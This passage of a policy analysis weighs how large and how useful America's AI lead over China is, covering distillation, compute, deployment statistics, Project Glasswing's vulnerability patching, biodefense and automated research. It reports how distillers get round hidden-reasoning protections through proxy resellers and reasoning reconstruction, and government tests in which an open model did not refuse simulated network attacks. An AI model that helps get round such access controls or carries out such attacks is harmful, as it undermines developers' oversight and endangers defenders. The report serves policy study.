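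Fist and colleagues, also writing for IFP, use different numbers. They give the United States a tenfold advantage in compute and a lead of about eight months, which would grow to about 15 if American companies could stop distillation. A tenfold advantage in compute would give a 15-month lead by itself only if effective compute grew about sixfold a year, much more slowly than the other estimates suggest. At those faster rates, a 15-month lead would also require about a threefold advantage in something else, such as methods or data. The discrepancy may be partly because the tenfold ratio compares whole countries, while the 16-fold ratio compares their top developers.

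Fist and colleagues also estimate that the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold, which they say would add several months. The formula gives ten more months for a rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Adding these to the present eight and the seven from distillation gives about 25 months. That total is probably too high because the effects overlap. They note that a small student model learns less from a large teacher, so Chinese developers with a hundredth of the compute, who would train smaller models, would gain less from distillation and lose less if it stopped.

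These estimates are less independent than they look. Fist and colleagues attribute their seven-month figure to an unnamed "US industry estimate", and the industry wants the US government to act against distillation. Saif Khan, who said in the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation, is one of Fist's co-authors. 80,000 Hours and Heffernan use the same 16-fold ratio. The main outside check is Epoch AI's guess that distillation recovers "a factor of several" in effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a factor of four equals about six months, which is close to IFP's figure, but Epoch calls the guess weak.

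Some practitioners think distillation matters less. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. He argues that the big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, which works better than training on another model's attempts because those don't match what it would do itself. On this view, a Chinese developer still has to pay for the most expensive stage.

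The amount of compute that stage takes supports both sides. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Beren's argument implies that distillation can't replace this computation. But a student model that starts from a better position may need much less of it, as DeepSeek's small distilled models suggest, at least in mathematics.

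Distillation also helps with some skills more than others, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues. A developer can gain a lot from a little data in a skill for which it lacks a full training pipeline, and much less in other skills. According to ChinaTalk, agentic coding accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers in February. K3 is near the frontier in coding but months behind in mathematics and cyber skills, which is what one would expect if distillation helped most with coding, or if Moonshot worked hardest on coding.

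ChinaTalk argues that distillation is only part of the benefit of following, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training environments and datasets for much less, and copy methods that others have shown to work. It therefore expects drafting to be worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. But in IFP's estimate, 6.5 months of distillation and 6.5 months of remaining lead already add up to the 13 that compute would give. If drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, either distillation is worth less than IFP estimates, or the United States also has advantages that the compute ratio does not capture.

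The countermeasures of autumn 2026 could in principle show how much distillation helps Chinese models, which should fall further behind if it stops. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But distillers can still get access to Claude from resellers that use proxies abroad, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, the customer can also see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, even when its reasoning is hidden.

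The experiment is also confounded because Washington restricted chip rentals abroad at almost the same time. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the end of distillation contributed.

### One project or many

The formula treats a country as a single developer, but no country puts all its chips into one model. In Epoch AI's data, the compute ratio between individual American and Chinese training runs varies widely. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but only about four times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 2.4 points higher on ECI, which is within the margin of error. Several of these compute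 estimates are speculative, but a single pair of models is clearly a poor guide to the national ratio.

Export controls also affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. A company that is short of chips can still gather enough for one competitive model if it cuts back on other uses, such as experiments and serving customers. Followers should need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown what works, so they could put a larger share of their compute into the final run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax does spend a larger share on final training runs, but Zhipu does not. The comparison covered only three companies, so it is weak evidence.

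A government could go further and combine the chips of many companies in one project. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China puts chips worth 10 percent of the world's compute into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the United States as a whole would still have five times as much as China. By the formula, the company's advantage gives it a lead of about two or three months, while AI Futures Project expects three to six. On the same estimates, OpenAI has at least 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek, which gives it a lead of seven to ten months. China could therefore erase most of the lead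 by pooling the chips it already has.

This would be harder than the calculation suggests. AI Futures Project assumed that China has 15 percent of the world's compute, but Epoch's ownership figure for the end of 2025 is just over 5 percent. Even if China combined all of that, an American company with 15 to 20 percent would have three to four times as much, which is worth five or six months. Many of China's other chips are smuggled or rented, and a government can't easily move chips from a Malaysian data center into a national cluster. Huawei's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, so it is hard to use both in one training run.

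In 2026 the leading Chinese models still came from several competing companies, so there is no sign yet of the merger that AI Futures Project imagined. The United States could also concentrate its compute, and it has far more. But a merger would take compute away from the other companies' products and experiments, and American companies have more paying customers to lose.

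## What is a lead in deployment, and how does it help defenders?

A lead of six to eight months in capability helps only if people use the better models during those months. Deployment includes use by a country's firms, households, government and armed forces, as well as use of its models abroad. In its paper on competition with China, Anthropic treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate contests. It considers both less important than having the most capable models, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster.

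### Adoption at home

Surveys of business AI use give very different answers for the same country. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. For most of 2025 it asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said yes. Late that year it began asking about AI used in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent, although firms' actual use had hardly changed.

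The Census figure is far below the 65 percent that Qian and Liu cite for American enterprises, partly because most American firms are tiny. Qian and Liu's figures, including 83 percent for China, match a 2024 survey of 1,600 decision-makers that the software company SAS commissioned. A senior manager at a big company can truthfully say that the company uses AI if one department uses a chatbot. Chinese managers may also be readier to say so because their government is urging everyone to adopt AI.

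Counts of individual users disagree just as much. China's official internet statistics agency, CNNIC, counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or about 43 percent of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16 percent of working-age people in China used such tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States. CNNIC asks people whether they have used any generative AI product, which is an easy standard to meet. Microsoft extrapolates from data on its own software, which captures little of what people do with Chinese apps on Chinese phones. China is well ahead of the United States if CNNIC's figure is comparable to Microsoft's American one, and well behind if Microsoft is right about both countries.

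China's targets are also hard to interpret. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Phone makers could meet much of that target by installing an assistant on every new phone, whether or not the owners use it.

China's advantage looks clearest in factories, but in 2024 China and the United States installed robots at about the same rate per manufacturing worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China that year, almost nine times the 34,200 in the United States, but China also has roughly eight times as many manufacturing workers. Many of these robots repeat a fixed movement and use no AI model.

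| Measure | United States | China | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | About 18% | No equivalent | Depends heavily on the wording |
| Enterprises using generative AI (Qian and Liu) | 65% | 83% | Asks managers, and one department's use may count |
| People using generative AI, end of 2025 (CNNIC) | Not covered | 43% | Counts light use |
| People using generative AI, late 2025 (Microsoft) | 28% | 16% | Sees little of Chinese apps |
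| New industrial robots, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | Ignores the size of the workforce, and many use no AI |

These figures suggest that China is ahead in the number of people and machines it reaches, mainly because it is so large, but they can't establish which country is ahead in domestic deployment overall.

### Use abroad and by the state

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly outside China. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they trailed American models in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.

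Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve a million customers. Download counts also leave out closed models, which most large American developers sell. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says businesses still adopt closed frontier models more than Chinese open ones. A download also earns the Chinese developer nothing directly, and the user may well run the model on American chips.

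Government use is the hardest to measure. American civilian agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, but the lists leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic also claims that a state could deploy a new capability within weeks. This is plausible for hacking tools, which are only software, but much less so for weapons that need testing and trained crews.

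### Ding's case for spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more to a country's rise than inventing it. These technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have uses in nearly every industry and keep improving for decades. A rival theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting its profits until others catch up. Ding expects most of the gains to come later, as many industries become more productive, so the country that spreads the technology most widely benefits most.

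Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, he emphasizes the spread of iron machinery through many trades over cotton, the usual explanation for Britain's rise. Britain managed this spread because it had so many ordinary mechanics, though France had the stronger scientific elite.

Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers' wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the technical schools that trained their engineers. In the late twentieth century Japan captured much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, and American universities trained more software engineers.

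In all three cases the winner had many competent engineers who could adapt the technology to particular trades. Ding therefore recommends training many such people as well as a few stars. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that counts of papers and patents therefore overstate its strength. The robot figures are not enough to test this claim, because they cover only one industry's use of one kind of machine.

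Ding's argument rests on only three cases, and in each the technology took decades to spread. On that timescale a lead of eight months hardly matters. The argument would be weaker if AI systems began to automate AI research, since a small lead in capability might then grow before anybody else could adopt the technology. It also applies poorly to uses that give an immediate advantage, such as a model that can break into a rival's networks. It is most convincing for growth in ordinary industries such as health care, where workers have to change how they do their jobs before AI saves them much time.

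### Heim's case for counting chips

Widespread use also takes chips, which is why Lennart Heim thinks a lead in compute matters even when two countries have equally good models. In a 2025 commentary that RAND republished, he asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees" who work remotely. Each one occupies some computing power for as long as it works, so

number of AI workers = compute available for inference / compute each worker uses

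With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many AI workers of equal quality. Even if China can get enough chips to train a competitive model, it may not have enough to run that model for everyone who could use it.

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. They did not, but his argument does not depend on that prediction, because the American advantage is larger if American models are better as well as more numerous.

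The ratio of ten holds only if both countries' models need the same compute for the same work. If Chinese models needed only a third as much, the ratio would fall to about 3.3. There is some evidence that they need less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares pairs of models by cost on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, or about a forty-fifth as much. These are list prices, which include profit margins, so the difference in compute is probably much smaller than 45-fold. A lower price also doesn't help on tasks that the model can't do.

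American chips also serve foreign customers, so not all of Heim's extra workers work for American firms. And a company that doesn't know what to do with AI won't benefit from a larger supply of it. Compute limits how much AI a country can use, and the skills that Ding describes affect how close it comes to that limit.

### The defenders' window

Cybersecurity is where a capability lead can most clearly be turned into safety. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a machine. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw, and a patch is an update that removes it. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders. If its developer gives it only to the people who maintain important software, they can find and patch vulnerabilities before a rival or a criminal has an equally good model.

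Fist and colleagues estimated that China lagged by about eight months, so they expected Chinese organizations to match Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. That left the United States "around 4 months" to prepare, counting from the report's publication in August. The model's limited release was in April, so about half of the eight months had already passed. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a longer estimate, that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

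Criminals are more likely to get a powerful model when somebody publishes its weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI therefore treats the gap between open and closed models as the time defenders have to prepare.

To measure that gap, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran models through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results.

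AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did little to get their best performance. But it warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. The range is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI finds for the general capability of open models.

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then about to become the strongest open model. CAISI (2026) published the results.

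| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked (of 41) | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit when given known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The American average of 76.2 percent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the gap into months.

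The one complete attack is less reassuring than the averages, because an attacker doesn't need a model that usually succeeds. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that one long run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so repeated attempts may be affordable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

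However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The simulated network also has no defenders, and an attacker who fails nine times against a real company may well set off an alarm. The result shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, badly defended network by itself if somebody gives it initial access.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic's program for using the window, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

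The best-documented success is in the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its engineers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of those bugs for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. Some bugs in Mozilla's published sample had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

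Mozilla's engineers told the model that a particular part of the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. The test mattered because earlier models had produced many plausible reports of bugs that didn't exist. A separate system then removed duplicates and passed the remaining reports to engineers. Over 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

Mozilla attributes the improvement partly to better models and partly to better techniques for directing them. It had built the system while using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and could swap in Mythos Preview when it arrived. An organization that started from nothing in April would have spent part of its window building such a system. A high-severity bug is also not a successful attack by itself, since an attacker usually has to combine several to take over Firefox.

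Results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are much less impressive. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the results on May 22.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious among those checked | 1,094 |
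| Reported to maintainers, including some reports nobody had checked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic said it expected many more patches soon, because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosing it had only begun. It also said some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

Few patches followed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public records after almost five months. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its list of disclosures showed 202 fixed and its dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

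Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and listed 217 as fixed. That is 0.6 percent of the findings and about 4 percent of the 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

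These counts probably understate what Glasswing achieved, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's open-source records do not appear to include fixes that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. But the security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that outsiders can't check the data because Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, defenders gained little from having it before everybody else. AISI's tests show a large jump, but mostly in carrying out attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws in source code.

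The contrast between Mozilla and the volunteer projects suggests that a shortage of people limited the program more than the quality of the model did. Anthropic's own data support this. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could work this quickly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Ding's argument also implies that the benefit of a new technology depends on how many competent people can use it.

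### Why slow patching wastes the lead

A patch protects a computer only after its owner installs it. Until then, it can increase the risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to take skill and time, but Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a finding by Google's security researchers that at least one group of attackers can now turn a new patch into a working attack without human involvement. If only the defender knew about the flaw beforehand, publishing the patch starts a race between attackers and everyone who has yet to install it.

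The number of patches makes that race harder to win. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, including more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. A hospital that tests updates before installing them, in case they disable its equipment, can't easily do ten times as much testing. Patches can't fix some equipment. The firewall maker SonicWall has told customers to replace one generation of its products immediately.

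The delays add up quickly. Suppose a company that makes software for water utilities joined Glasswing on June 2, then spent a month searching its code and another month writing patches. Its patches would come out in early August. If the utilities took three months to install them, they would finish in early November, only about two months before Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organizations to have an equally capable model. If the lag were four months, as AISI measured for some earlier models, the defenders' head start would end just as the patches came out.

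Most software flaws never lead to a known attack. Hackaday reports that only around 200 of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of those that attackers have used. An organization that can't install every patch can start with that list, as federal agencies must. Those agencies had three days to fix one recent flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. But the list covers only attacks that somebody noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a patch existed, according to Help Net Security.

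Some defenses work even when patches arrive late. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs. Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block a whole class of attacks, and its engineers later watched Mythos Preview repeatedly try attacks of that kind and fail.

Fist and colleagues propose using AI to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of important code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. They want this finished before 2030, a timeline several times longer than any current estimate of the window. They also estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so defenders will have to repeat the work for each new generation of models.

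### Why biological defense takes longer

A lead of several months is less useful against biological attacks. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers are limited mainly by information, including practical laboratory skills, and that AI can supply more and more of it. Defenders need factories, stockpiles, detection networks and buildings with clean air, which better information can help them design but not build.

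Regulators authorized the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. No vaccine for a new disease had ever been developed so quickly, and producing and delivering billions of doses took much longer. At that speed, defenders with an eight-month lead would not have a vaccine by the end of it, even if they knew on the first day which virus an attacker would build. They usually won't know, because an engineered virus can differ from anything in nature. Doctors can't vaccinate people against every possible virus the way a software company can patch a flaw before anyone attacks it.

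Fist and colleagues say researchers dispute whether AI meaningfully helps novices make biological weapons, and the measured effect was not statistically significant as of mid-2025. Models have since improved on every biology test, including tests of practical laboratory skills. Fist and colleagues recommend preparing now because defenses take a long time to build. They want Congress to pay for respirator stockpiles and standby factories for medicines, and to require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. They also want the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on a system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and samples from travelers and patients.

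DNA screening is the measure most likely to be finished within a lead of several months, because it mainly requires a law and some software, while the others take years. As long as only closed models have a dangerous biological capability, their developers can refuse requests and watch for suspicious users. Once an open-weight model has it, anyone who downloads the model can avoid those safeguards, whether or not the factories are ready.

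## How far can the dimensions come apart?

American defenders had the best model for finding software flaws but too few people to fix them. Whole countries can also be strong in one part and weak in another. The table compares the two leaders with the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which have attracted data centers without building frontier models.

Most of the adoption figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The US figure comes from the company's summary, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and Microsoft's figure for China is a few months older.

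| Country | Compute | Algorithms, judged by its best models | Talent (share of traced NeurIPS authors working there, 2025) | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of AI compute since 2022 | At the frontier | 34% | 31.3% of working-age people use generative AI |
| China | About 10% | Six to eight months behind | 41% | About 16% (Microsoft), or 43% of the whole population (CNNIC) |
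| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts of data centers announced | No frontier model | Part of the 25% in all other countries | 70.1% |
| Malaysia | 1.4 gigawatts of data centers | No frontier model | Part of the same 25% | About half its data center capacity serves the Chinese market |

The United States has the most chips and the best models but ranks only 21st in adoption. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, mostly with other countries' models. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, Microsoft credits good infrastructure, coordinated policy and digital readiness, and finds that these can work without frontier models or data centers. The Emirates are also small and rich, and the measure counts anyone who has tried a chatbot, so their first place doesn't mean Emirati companies get more out of AI than American ones.

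Chips don't necessarily go where the researchers are. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the top places to build data centers, and finds that how quickly a site can start running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year earlier. This favors any government that can approve a site and connect it to the grid quickly, even if it has no AI laboratory. Much of the Gulf's capacity is still only planned, though, and Europe 2031 warns that such projects may face more risk of delay or failure than American and European ones.

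Hosting chips also gives a country less control than the table suggests. Malaysia does not require data centers to reveal who uses them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Under the American rental rule of November 2026, a supplier must find out who the users are before shipping chips there. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia depends on American suppliers and Chinese customers, and either can leave. The owner of one of its large data center businesses lost an eighth of its market value within days in November, as investors tried to judge how much it relied on Megaspeed.

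Neither country has become a major trainer of models so far. A chart Dror Poleg made from Epoch's data shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

### What pulls the dimensions together

Money is the strongest link between the dimensions. Better models attract paying customers, and developers use the revenue to buy chips and train better models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which is close to the ratio of Chinese to American compute. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese companies.

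The similar ratios don't prove that revenue comes first, since a company with more chips can also serve more customers. Revenue and chips probably each help to increase the other. JPMorganChase reports that American AI companies have argued in Washington that export and investment restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay at the frontier. They would profit from looser rules, but revenue does help them do that.

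Extra revenue may also buy less of an advantage in compute within a few years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown because others held most of the world's AI chips. If the two labs come to hold a much larger share, their growth would depend on how fast factories make chips.

Researchers also tend to move to countries with more chips, because they can test more ideas there and the companies pay better. But American chips now attract fewer Chinese graduates, more of whom stay at home.

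JPMorganChase adds that deployment also improves algorithms, because widely used models generate data that helps train later ones. This effect is strongest when a company runs its model for its customers. A factory that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own machines doesn't have to send any data back to the developer.

### What pushes them apart

Export controls can increase the American advantage in compute year after year without much slowing the spread of methods, which reach rivals within months. Hardware is easy to control because few companies make it and a government can stop a shipment of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

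Renting weakened these controls because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule reverses that position for AI chips. But the Bureau had earlier asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to restrict it, so opponents can easily argue that the rule exceeds the Bureau's powers.

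Foreign models also let a country deploy AI widely even if it is weak in compute, algorithms and talent and has no developers of its own. A bank in Abu Dhabi can use the best American model on the day of its release, and a small company anywhere can download a Chinese one. But a country that relies on foreign models gives up the revenue and can lose access if the supplier or its government withholds the next model.

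### How the United States lost its lead in weather forecasting

Numerical weather prediction, an older technology, shows what can happen to such a combination over decades. It calculates future weather from the present state of the atmosphere and the equations of physics. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) covers its early history. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the calculation by hand in 1922 and got wildly wrong answers. In 1950 a team that included Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann published the first computer forecasts, after working for 33 days and nights on ENIAC, a US Army computer that needed 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

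After 1945 the United States had the computers, many of the best scientists and a government willing to pay. In 1953 its civilian, air force and navy weather services formed a joint unit, which was issuing regular computer forecasts by 1955. The forecasts were disappointing at first and began to improve only in 1958. Around 1960 the computers started to outperform human forecasters. Even with these advantages, the United States needed about five years of daily use to get a clear benefit.

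| Country | Computer acquired for forecasting | Regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |

Sweden produced the first operational computer weather forecasts despite American export controls. Its state computing board had wanted to buy American machines, but in 1948 the State Department signaled that it would tightly control their export, so the board built its own. Its second computer, BESK, drew heavily on von Neumann's Princeton design. The Swedish-American meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had moved back to Stockholm, persuaded the air force to pay for forecasts, which it used in a 1954 exercise with 45,000 troops. A government with the know-how could then build a first-rate computer in a few years, which nobody can do with an AI chip today. Washington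 loosened the controls in the 1960s, and competition from IBM then helped to crush Sweden's computer industry. Beijing can protect Huawei from such competition by blocking imports, as it did with the H200.

Japan had scientists working on numerical weather forecasting years before its weather agency had a computer. A group at Tokyo University published a series of papers on the method as early as 1950, with so little money that its students worked as tutors and its largest grant came from a newspaper. The weather agency got a computer in 1959 and began issuing regular forecasts with it that year, but by the early 1960s nearly a dozen of the group's students had left for American universities. Yang attributes their departure to poor career prospects in Japan and generous American immigration policy.

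Britain was short of computers too, and at one point borrowed time on a machine that the catering company Lyons had built for its own business. But even after buying its own computer, it waited six years to begin computer forecasts. The head of its program disliked the idea of machines replacing forecasters. A new director arrived in 1965 and announced that computer forecasts would begin within a month. His staff had asked for six to twelve months, but they met the deadline.

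In Yang's five countries, practice closely followed access to a computer, though Britain's case shows that access was not enough. In the later American decline, the gap was between the country's compute and its weather agency's. American companies still dominated chip design, and the Department of Energy owned the largest supercomputers in the world. But by 2025 NOAA, the American weather agency, had a supercomputer capable of eight quadrillion calculations a second, while the European weather center had one capable of 30 quadrillion. American forecasts were less accurate than European and British ones. Yang blames the smaller computer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the centers also differ in how they feed observations into their models.

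Yang thinks Google DeepMind is now probably the world's best developer of AI weather models. It is a private laboratory in London with an American owner, so it is not clear which country should get the credit.

### If AI systems do the research

In the 1950s, people used machines for arithmetic but did the research themselves. If AI systems took over the research as well, a country's talent and algorithms would come to depend on its compute, because its researchers would run on chips.

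A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that researchers and experiments contribute equally to progress:

research output = √researchers × √compute

The United States has roughly 0.8 times as many traced NeurIPS authors as China. It has about seven times as much compute counted by where chips end up (see the table of countries), and at least 13 times as much counted by who owns them, so ten is a fair round figure. American research output would then be about √0.8 × √10, or 2.8 times China's. If AI systems replaced the researchers, and both countries used the same share of their chips to run them, the United States would also have ten times as many researchers. Its advantage in output would rise to √10 × √10, or tenfold, and China's larger pool of trained people would no longer count. The advantage would be larger still if American AI researchers were also better because they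 ran on better models.

The equal weights are a guess, although the AI Futures Project's estimate that a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 25-fold implies nearly the same weights. The model also leaves out leaks. If Chinese companies learn American methods within months, ten times the research output won't give the United States algorithms ten times better than China's.

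A bigger claim is that automated research would keep accelerating, as each generation of AI builds a better one faster. Whether it can depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, its AI researchers get twice as much done each time its software becomes twice as good, and the first doubling takes a year. If doubling the total research effort so far is enough to double the software's quality twice, the next two doublings take 8.5 months and six months, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is enough for only half a doubling, they take two years and four years, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding chips.

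Nothing measured so far looks like the runaway case. Fist and colleagues report that AI systems are taking on more research tasks with each new generation. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, against 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Yet in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup in the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have started a steeper trend, but Anthropic sells those models, and one generation is too little evidence to establish a trend.

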